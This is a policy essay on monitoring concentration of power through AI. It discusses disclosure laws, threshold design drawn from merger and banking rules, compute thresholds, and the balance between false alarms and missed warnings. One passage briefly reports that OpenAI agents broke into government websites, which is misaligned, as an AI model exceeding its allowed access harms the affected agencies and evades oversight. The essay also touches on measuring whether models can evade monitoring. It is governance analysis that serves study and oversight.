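On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent external auditor. An independent committee of each company's board should then receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

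The commitment creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Görgen adds that no public authority receives the audit reports.

The commitment has some merit because the companies promised an outside audit, which California's SB 53 does not require. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was only a start, and the document allows for later legislation.

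A monitor would still learn almost nothing from it, because the results stay inside the companies. A board committee's independence also depends on who elects the directors. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace the directors who receive the company's audits. At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the board, so a committee there may have more protection from management. A monitor can only tell these cases apart by reading the commitment alongside the companies' securities filings.

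Earlier promises have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments they made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they made public, but safeguards that nobody outside a company can confirm are of little use to a monitor.

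### Objections, and what confidential reporting can solve

Developers can fairly object that figures on their research would help competitors. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason. One answer is for developers to report confidentially and for only aggregates to be made public, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Bank supervisors have long collected detailed figures from individual banks and published totals for the sector. SB 53 similarly requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information on safety incidents from January 2027.

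The choice of aggregate matters a great deal. Suppose five developers report how many times faster their research goes because of AI.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Leader divided by runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even field | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.12 | 1.05 |
| One company ahead | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.12 | 2.2 |

The mean is the same in both cases, so the authority should also publish the ratio between the top two companies, perhaps in bands such as "below 1.5" and "above 2". Statistical offices commonly withhold a total when one or two companies account for most of it, because rivals could use it to work out those companies' figures. Under that rule, a total could be removed from the dashboard just as one company gained a large lead. The law would have to require the ratio to be published even then. Rivals might guess which company was leading, but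 that seems acceptable when the lead is large enough to threaten everyone else.

Some information is too dangerous to collect, such as the names of the people who can alter a model, so a law should require disclosure only of how many such people there are. Government computers may not be safe for the other disclosed data either. Görgen reports that OpenAI agents got into Commerce Department and SEC websites in mid-2026, and that outside researchers found the intrusions.

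Cost is a weak objection from companies the size of Anthropic, which already have to produce audited accounts. It is a more serious problem for the officials who have to read the reports, because a report gives no warning if nobody has time to check it. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

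The hardest objection is that a government could misuse the data. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A president who wanted to seize power could use confidential reports to learn which company had the strongest unreleased system and how few people controlled it. Confidentiality makes this worse, because the president would see the details while the public saw only aggregates.

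A law can reduce the danger but not remove it. It could require that the same reports go to two bodies that don't answer to the same person, such as a federal agency and a state authority. It could also set the formula and publication date for each aggregate, so that no official could quietly withhold an unfavorable figure. Reports on the government's own use of AI should be public wherever possible, since trade secrets are rarely a good reason for officials to hide how they exercise power.

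### What a purpose-made law would add

A law to reveal AI power concentration could be short, because existing filings contain much of the data on ownership, revenue and contracts.

| New item | Nearest existing duty | What developers or public bodies would report | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of models | None | Size of the smallest group that can alter a model and put it to use, with an update within days if it falls | The number |
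| Lead of unreleased systems | SB 53's summaries on internal use | Results of the same tests on the best internal and best released systems | The gap, in bands |
| AI's part in research | None that covers it directly | Computing capacity used for research and the measured speed-up | The ratio between the top two developers |
| Control of private developers | New York's ownership information | Who holds the votes and who appoints directors | All of it |
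| The state's dependence on AI | Agency inventories and the EU database | Who can suspend each system, and the results of a yearly drill without AI | Full results for civil offices, totals for police and armed forces |

Fines would have to grow with the size of the company, as they do in the EU. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An auditor with access to the original records would also have to check the confidential reports, since outsiders can't verify aggregate figures.

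Developers could report on control almost immediately, because they must already know who has access to their models and who holds the votes. The figures on research need an agreed definition first, and public bodies would need time to prepare their drills. The law would also cover little outside its own market. The EU can demand records from a Chinese developer that offers its models in Europe, but it can't make the Chinese government disclose which models its police and army use.

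## What a threshold is and where its level comes from

Disclosure laws could supply the figures for a dashboard, but somebody still has to decide which figures should cause alarm. Setting a threshold means making that decision before the readings come in. If the level is chosen afterward, everyone already knows which company or government it would flag, and the choice becomes a dispute about that actor.

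### Levels, rates, combinations and events

The simplest threshold is a level. For example, a monitor might issue an alert when the five largest owners hold 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they held 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, so this threshold would not yet have produced an alert. A threshold on the rate of change, such as four percentage points a year, would have produced one, because the share was rising by about 4.6 points a year. At that pace, it would pass 75% in late 2026.

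Rates are noisier than levels because they depend on two measurements. If each estimate of the share may be off by three points, the change between them may be off by six. A rate threshold also won't trigger when a share has settled at 90%.

A threshold on a combination, such as weak oversight together with a large compute share, suits cases in which neither reading means much alone.

Some thresholds are single events, such as the dismissal of an oversight body. These need no scale, but the event must be defined carefully. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed around 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from the inside. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with one member and no quorum. A monitor watching for the abolition of oversight bodies would have missed the loss of the quorum, because the board still legally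 existed. A better definition is that the body can no longer lawfully act, which also covers seats left empty. Neither dismissal involved AI, so a monitor would have to consider such events together with the government's use of AI.

Most warning systems use several bands, so that a small change in a reading doesn't take the host straight from no alert to an alarm. The levels below are only illustrations.

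| Kind | Indicator | Watch | Warning | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | AI's speed-up of research at the top developer, divided by the runner-up's | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Rate | Yearly rise in the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
| Combination | Weakness of oversight and compute share, each from 0 to 1 | Both above 0.4 | Both above 0.5 | Both above 0.7 |
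| Event | State of an oversight body | A seat stays empty for six months | The body loses its quorum | The government ignores a court order to restore it |

A reading that hovers around 1.5 would move in and out of the warning band every quarter. The usual fix is to make the band harder to leave than to enter, for example by requiring two readings in a row below 1.4.

### Four ways to fix a level

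Calibrating a threshold on past events means choosing the level that best separated the cases that ended badly from those that didn't. Bank supervisors can do this because they have dozens of banking crises to study. AI power concentration in the full sense has never happened, so there are no past cases to calibrate on.

Plotters have attempted close to 500 coups since 1950, and about half succeeded. These power grabs without AI can help a monitor choose which events to watch for, such as the sudden replacement of army commanders. They are much less useful for setting threshold levels, because the plotters needed other people to cooperate. A warning that depended on a leader winning over most senior officers might never come if the army's AI systems obeyed the leader anyway.

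Oil states are a closer match for the slow route, since a government that relies on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers. The International Monetary Fund has classed countries as resource-rich when natural resources supply at least 20% of government revenue or exports. A monitor could borrow that figure for revenue from AI companies, but the IMF used it to sort economies, and it doesn't mark the point at which citizens lose influence. Norway has passed 20% and remains a strong democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

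Old monopolies are also poor guides to where a threshold should be set. Standard Oil refined around 90% of American oil at its peak, and the Supreme Court still broke it up in 1911. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, a kind of power that market share would not have measured.

Statistical outliers need no past disasters. A monitor could flag any developer more than two standard deviations above the average. With few developers, though, this rule can't work. In a group of n, no member can be further above the mean than

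(n − 1) / √n

standard deviations, when the standard deviation is the usual sample version. For five developers the limit is 1.79. If AI speeds up research at four of them by factors of 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 and at the fifth by 4, the leader is 1.78 standard deviations above the mean. Raising its factor to 40 would still leave it below 1.79. Comparing a developer with its own past avoids this problem, but a company that has always been dominant would then look normal.

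Expert judgement can draw on reasoning about how the danger works. Cotra's point that a three-month lead becomes worth thirty months when AI makes research ten times faster suggests one possible threshold:

lead in months × research speed-up > 12

The alert would come at a lead of six months if the speed-up were 2, and at five weeks if it were 10. The formula lets others criticise the experts' reasoning, but the 12 is still a judgement, and experts disagree widely about the speed-up too. A host could publish the spread of the panel's answers and use it to set the bands, with "watch" at the level that worries the most cautious quarter of the panel and "act" at the level that worries three-quarters.

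A legal or moral line rests on a principle. Armed forces with nuclear weapons commonly require two people to act together to use one. By the same principle, a monitor could raise the alarm whenever one person can alter and deploy a leading AI model alone. Data on past disasters would not change that line. However, whoever gains power may be able to move a legal line, as presidents have done by abolishing term limits through lawful amendments. A monitor should therefore count a change to the line as an event in its own right.

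For AI power concentration, lines of principle are the best basis for thresholds on control and on oversight bodies. Thresholds on leads and shares will have to depend on expert judgement for now.

### Merger policy in the United States

The best-known concentration thresholds apply to mergers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued the current Merger Guidelines in December 2023. The Trump administration kept them in February 2025, and Akimitsu still treated their levels as current in August 2026. The agencies presume that a merger will harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence.

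When two companies with shares of a and b per cent merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. A market with shares of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% has an HHI of 1,850. If the two smallest companies merge, the HHI rises by 200, to 2,050, so the presumption applies.

It would not have applied under the previous guidelines, from 2010, which required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. The agencies used 1,800 and 100 in 1982, raised both levels in 2010 and returned to the old ones in 2023, citing experience and new evidence. The 30% level comes from a 1963 decision in which the Supreme Court found that 30% was clearly too much but declined to name the smallest share that would be. These levels therefore combine expert judgement with legal precedent, and whether a merger is suspect can change from one decade to another.

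The 30% rule can catch mergers that the HHI limit misses. Akimitsu puts the HHI for use of leading AI models at about 1,150. If two developers with 18% each merged, the index would rise to 1,798, just under the limit, but their joint share of 36% would still trigger the presumption.

A monitor could copy the way merger rules combine a level with a change, but not the rest of the arrangement. Merger rules apply only when companies merge, so Nvidia could reach 83% of the AI chip market through its own growth without triggering them. Measured concentration also depends on how officials define the market. Akimitsu cites research in which concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. American merger law also doesn't cover some of the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain. One foreign company makes the machines that print the most advanced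 chips, which gives an HHI of 10,000, and one country produces almost all the world's gallium.

### The countercyclical buffer for banks

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, designed its countercyclical capital buffer after the financial crisis of 2008. Banks should build up extra capital while credit is booming and be free to use it when losses come. The Committee's guide measures a boom by the credit-to-GDP gap:

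gap = credit as a percentage of GDP − long-run trend of that percentage

The trend is a smooth curve that statisticians fit using only the data available at the time. The gap then determines the add-on, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments weighted by how risky they are:

- gap of 2 points or less: add-on = 0
- gap between 2 and 10 points: add-on = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8
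- gap of 10 points or more: add-on = 2.5

If credit stands at 156% of GDP and its trend at 150%, the gap is 6 points and the add-on is 2.5 × 4 / 8 = 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion of capital.

The Committee based both ends of the scale on past banking crises. It wanted the gap to pass the lower level early enough for banks to raise capital before a crisis, but not in normal times. It wanted the gap to reach the upper level before the worst crises. Because the scale is sliding, a small error in the gap changes the add-on only slightly. For example, gaps of 5.9 and 6.1 lead to nearly the same add-on.

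The credit gap has a mixed record. Gaps were large before 2008 in several countries that then had severe crises, including Spain and Ireland. But Germany had no such gap. Its banks lost heavily on foreign investments while credit at home was subdued. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the Federal Reserve found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because a trend is hard to estimate at the end of the data.

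A credit boom also keeps the trend high for years after the collapse, so new lending looks harmless. In the late 2010s, the Bank of England set a buffer of 1% although the guide indicated zero. When the pandemic began in 2020, the UK, Sweden and Hong Kong could cut their buffers to support lending, while most other Committee members had little or nothing to release. The Committee has since supported countries that hold a positive buffer in normal times.

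A monitor of AI power concentration could use the sliding scale, but it should be careful with gaps from a trend, because the Committee's method treats a perfectly straight rise as all trend. If the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies grew by one percentage point a year for thirty years, the gap would stay at zero even as the state came to depend on them. Gaps can reveal a sudden change, but detecting a slow one also requires fixed levels. The German case also suggests that countries should look beyond their own AI industry, since the power that affects them may build up abroad.

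### How compute thresholds go stale

AI laws mostly use thresholds on training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set 10²⁶ operations, which no known model had reached at the time, and California later adopted the same figure. The EU's figure is 10²⁵. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) explains that compute appeals to officials because they can count it and trace it through supply chains, whereas intentions and uses are hard to observe. Studies had also found that models improved predictably as developers trained them with more compute.

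That link has weakened, since most Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also confirmed this in December. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the models don't stay under the threshold merely because the count leaves it out. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

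California's law would still cover a company that has trained one model above the threshold. But duties for individual models, such as publishing a report on each new one, would not apply to the company's models below the threshold, however capable they are. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

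Improved training methods cause this decay. If they make training g times more efficient every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls after t years to

compute needed at the start / gᵗ

With g = 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Many would be far from the frontier by then. A dashboard that counted models above a fixed level could therefore include many unremarkable models and still miss a small one that mattered.

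### Indexing, relative thresholds and review

Indexing lowers the threshold each year in line with measured gains in efficiency. A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. The table compares them, assuming that efficiency triples and the largest run quadruples every year. Figures are in units of 10²⁵ operations.

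| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for today's best capability | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Largest training run | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Fixed threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Indexed threshold | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Relative threshold | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The indexed and relative thresholds move in opposite directions because they serve different purposes. The indexed threshold tracks a particular capability, such as helping someone design a weapon, that stays dangerous however many people have it. After two years, the relative threshold is about fourteen times too high to track such a capability. But it does track the leading developers, which is closer to what a monitor of power concentration needs. It also keeps the workload steady: Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run.

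Both repairs need figures that companies tend to keep secret. With indexing, errors compound. If efficiency triples every year but officials assume it doubles, the threshold is 3.4 times too high after three years. A relative threshold is set at the wrong level if the largest run is hidden. It also stops covering all other developers once the leader is more than ten times ahead, so a monitor should treat a sharp fall in the number of covered developers as a warning.

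Under scheduled review, people adjust the threshold. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends that a government agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. California's law already requires yearly recommendations on its definitions from January 2027, though the legislature would have to enact them. If efficiency triples in a year, even a yearly review done on time would leave the threshold off by a factor of three before each correction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a wider dilemma in which rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. Setting a review date reduces the risk of starting with an imperfect level.

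Regulators can also add individual cases, which is useful when a model is clearly important but falls below the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the high compute thresholds in American bills with the EU's lower one, which comes with a power to designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected in November 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The revenue and spending conditions answer most of his objection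 because they exempt small companies. Kaplan's disclosure four days later also makes 10²⁷ look too high for most Claude models.

### Replacing compute with another measure

A threshold on capability would avoid the decay altogether if researchers could agree on a measure. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers loss a much better guide than compute alone, since it also reflects gains in efficiency.

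But reinforcement learning can produce large gains that loss doesn't measure. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives a similar example from Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

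Measures of AI progress can also change at different rates. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while measures of capability have not sped up to match. A threshold on how fast loss falls would have triggered an alarm, while one on how fast capability rises might not have. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic therefore proposes to combine tests of finished models with measures of their ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI contributes to building new systems.

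### Who gains from the choice of measure

Gupta and Reddie argue that "measurement choices reallocate influence". When a rule depends on something only a few companies have, those companies gain influence over what evidence exists, which risks count and what oversight seems feasible. Large developers can also afford reporting and outside evaluation more easily than small laboratories can.

Gupta and Reddie's main example is American export policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department set limits on exports of chips and models, based on training compute and chip performance. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. In December the government approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that this happened because officials had never defined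 the harm they wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that the danger had changed before revising the limits. A change of government and commercial pressure might have led to the same reversal even with a better definition, but it would have been harder to justify.

Focusing on compute also draws attention away from uses of AI that need little of it. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's army runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A government might likewise be able to track its opponents with small systems, and someone monitoring only giant training runs could miss this tracking.

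The debate over loss and capability raises the same problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic are proposing the measures by which others would judge them, and a company that designs a measure knows best how to do well on it. Anthropic also built the index that the capability scores above come from. The proposals aren't necessarily self-serving, though. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more strong models at low compute.

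A monitor can limit this influence by defining the harm before choosing the measure, and by using at least one indicator that the monitored company neither designs nor supplies, such as customers' records of how much they depend on that company. The host should also publish its reasons for each level, so that anyone who later wants to move a threshold has to say which reason no longer holds.

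## Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

Even a well-chosen threshold leads to mistakes. A false alarm is a warning given when the danger is not developing, and a missed warning is a failure to warn when it is. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so whoever sets it needs to know how often each would happen and how much harm each would do.

### Error rates

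Each case a monitor watches, such as one company or government over one year, ends up in one of four cells.

| | Danger developing | No danger developing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Missed warning | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher when harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones.

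*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with breast cancer screening. If doctors order further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers but also alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might find 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Guesswork produces a diagonal line, because it flags dangerous and harmless cases equally often. Raising the whole curve takes better evidence, because changing the threshold only moves to another point on the same curve.

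### When to act

The best point depends on costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is developing, C_false the cost of acting when it isn't, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Weather forecasters use an equivalent rule, which is to take protective action when the probability of an event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule to a 1952 paper. Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Responding to an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, while a wolf that kills three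 sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf when the probability of a wolf reaches 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false. The first formula gives the same answer, because missing the wolf costs $540 more than responding to it, which is nine times the cost of a false alarm.

The rule depends on several strong assumptions. The probabilities have to be right on average, so that about one in ten cases rated at 10% is dangerous. The harms from a false alarm and a missed warning have to be measured on one scale, which is hard when one is a company's lost revenue and the other is people losing the ability to remove their rulers. The rule also applies only if nobody can wait for better evidence, a false alarm doesn't affect how people respond to later alarms, and the response removes the danger completely.

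The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If the response saves only a fraction e of C_miss, the condition becomes

p > C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss)

If a missed warning is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability cut-off for acting is 4.8% when the response works fully and 9.1% when it works half as well, so stronger evidence is needed to justify a less effective response.

### Why most alarms would be false

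Suppose the danger arises in 1% of watched cases a year, and the monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Over 10,000 yearly cases, the results would be:

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are true. A monitor watching 50 cases would raise about 2.5 false alarms and 0.4 true ones a year.

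Whether to act on such an alarm depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the cut-off is a 4.8% chance that the alarm is correct, and the authorities should act even though six out of seven alarms are false. If a miss is only four times as harmful, the cut-off is 20% and they shouldn't act on the alarm alone. The answer changes when a miss is about 6.2 times as harmful.

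There is also an upper limit, because a case without an alarm still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is more than about 470 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula favors acting against every company and government on the list, regardless of the monitor's results. The monitor can change a decision only when the ratio is between these two limits.

The 1% is the base rate, the share of monitored cases in which the danger occurs, and nobody knows it for AI power concentration. At a base rate of 0.1%, under 2% of alarms would be true, and at 5% nearly half would be. Across some 150 countries, ordinary coup attempts since 1950 come to roughly 4% per country per year, which suggests that 1% isn't absurd, though that average mixes very stable countries with very unstable ones.

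The hit rate is just as uncertain, since a model built on old cases can miss a new kind of event. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes a student project that modelled coup risk in 150 countries with data from 1980 to 2024. The models missed the 2021 assault on the US Capitol and the 2023 storming of Brazil's government buildings. They relied on structural conditions, such as military influence in government, which don't capture a crisis driven by political rhetoric.

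### How economists set warning thresholds

Economists have tested warning systems on many financial crises. *Leading indicators of currency crises*, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, tracks indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency collapses. A reading beyond an indicator's threshold is treated as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. These economists and later researchers judged indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. An indicator that works no better than chance has a ratio of 1, and lower is better.

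When crises are rare, minimising this ratio can lead to thresholds so strict that the system misses most of them. One indicator in Alessi and Detken's (2009) *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, based on unexpected growth in the world's money supply, had a false-alarm rate of 1% and a hit rate of 9%. Its ratio was an excellent 0.11, but it gave no warning in 91% of the quarters when it should have.

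Alessi and Detken therefore use a loss function, which states how much the policymaker minds each error:

loss = θ × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The weight θ runs from 0 to 1 and is high for someone who mainly fears missed warnings. An indicator's usefulness is how much it reduces the loss compared with always or never raising the alarm, whichever loses less. Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on asset price booms in 18 rich countries, looking for signals up to six quarters before a boom that badly damaged the economy. The table shows the best indicator for three values of θ when all countries use the same percentile as their threshold.

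| θ | Best indicator, as a gap from its trend | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Global private credit | 82% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | A country's GDP | 99% | 63% | 0.07 |

The indicators helped most when the policymaker cared about both false alarms and missed warnings. A policymaker who strongly feared one of these errors gained little from using the indicators compared with always or never raising the alarm.

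θ can mislead when the danger is rare, because it weighs error rates rather than individual errors. At a base rate of 1%, a miss that costs 20 times as much as a false alarm corresponds to a θ of only 0.17, since there are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one. Peter Sarlin's *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2013) adds the base rate to the formula, so that the weights apply to each single error. Alessi and Detken (2014), in a comment on it, objected that small changes in the weights could then change the result, and that their simpler version was easier to use. For a monitor of AI power concentration, Sarlin's version is better because officials would have to say what one missed warning would cost. The sensitivity is awkward, but it reflects real doubt about that cost.

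The financial results also suggest that a hit rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic. If a monitor of AI power concentration did only as well as the global credit gap, about 2.5% of its alarms would be true at a base rate of 1%. Acting on them would be wrong even if a miss were 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* cites a re-examination of Kaminsky and colleagues' method by the economist Hali Edison, who found that it helped identify countries vulnerable to a currency crisis but was prone to false alarms and could not predict when a crisis would come.

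Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, warn against choosing the threshold that would have worked best on past data. That threshold partly fits noise and moves whenever new data arrive, so a country can trigger an alarm although nothing there has changed. They recommend setting the threshold in advance, based only on the relative harm of false alarms and missed crises, which leads to the same formula as above. In their simulations, this did better on new data on average, though usually not by a statistically significant margin. A monitor with no past cases has to set its threshold this way anyway, but it also lacks the reliable probabilities the method needs.

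### The argument from irreversibility

The case for setting the alarm threshold very low has five premises:

1. Nobody can reverse AI power concentration once it is complete.
2. The authorities can reverse what they do after a false alarm.
3. A missed warning therefore costs far more than a false alarm.
4. Acting early would prevent much of the harm.
5. The more a miss costs compared with a false alarm, the lower the probability at which acting is right.

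The fifth premise follows from the formula, and the first has some support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company at the frontier could make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that power gained through AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, however, that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. This demand is fair because a legislature that still works can change both patent law and regulation.

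The first premise also describes the end of the process, while an alarm concerns an early step. If a later alarm has a 90% chance of catching what this one missed, while there is still time to act, the expected loss from a miss today is only about a tenth of the final loss. The slow route takes decades and may offer many such chances, but there may be none if a company's AI is rapidly speeding up its own research. The argument therefore supports a lower threshold for research speed-ups than for, for example, the share of tax revenue that comes from AI companies.

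The second premise is the weakest. Suppose the response to an alarm is to put a leading developer under the president's direct control, and this has a 20% chance of itself leading to permanent concentration. A false alarm then does at least a fifth as much harm as a missed warning. The cut-off for acting can't be lower than 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, however bad permanent concentration would be, because a worse outcome increases both harms in the same proportion. An alarm with a 14% chance of being true would not justify this response.

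There is no agreed figure for how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. The worse a miss is judged to be relative to a false alarm, the more evidence is needed to give the all-clear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm rate in question is 1%, and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%. Nobody monitoring governments or AI companies will have anywhere near that many observations.

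### Political costs and the "cry wolf" effect

False alarms do political damage even when officials raise them in good faith. A needless intervention can increase the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. For example, if a regulator wrongly stops the second-largest developer from using its best model for six months, the largest pulls further ahead.

Alessi and Detken believed that central bankers usually fear false alarms more than missed warnings. A central banker who ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger. One who acts on a correct signal may face it too, because nobody sees the crash that was prevented. People monitoring AI power concentration would have the same problem, since after a successful response the public would see only a company or government that never became dangerous.

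Repeated false alarms may also make people ignore warnings. Most of the evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings and found evidence that false alarms increase casualties. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The casualty figures are probably a better guide to behaviour because surveys record only what people say they do, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties.

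False alarms had a moderate effect in a controlled experiment where participants decided whether to salt icy roads, with advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often when 68% of recommendations to salt were false alarms (38 of 56) than when 64% were (29 of 45).

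Roulston and Smith calculated when a warning service should issue warnings if false alarms reduce compliance. When protection costs 1% of the potential loss, the standard rule is to warn at a probability of 1%. If the audience is moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold can be about 30%, and using it can halve the expected cost. These results hold when high-probability forecasts are fairly common. When such forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people ignore nearly every warning that is short of certain. A monitor of AI power concentration would probably be closer to the second situation, so raising its threshold would do little for its credibility.

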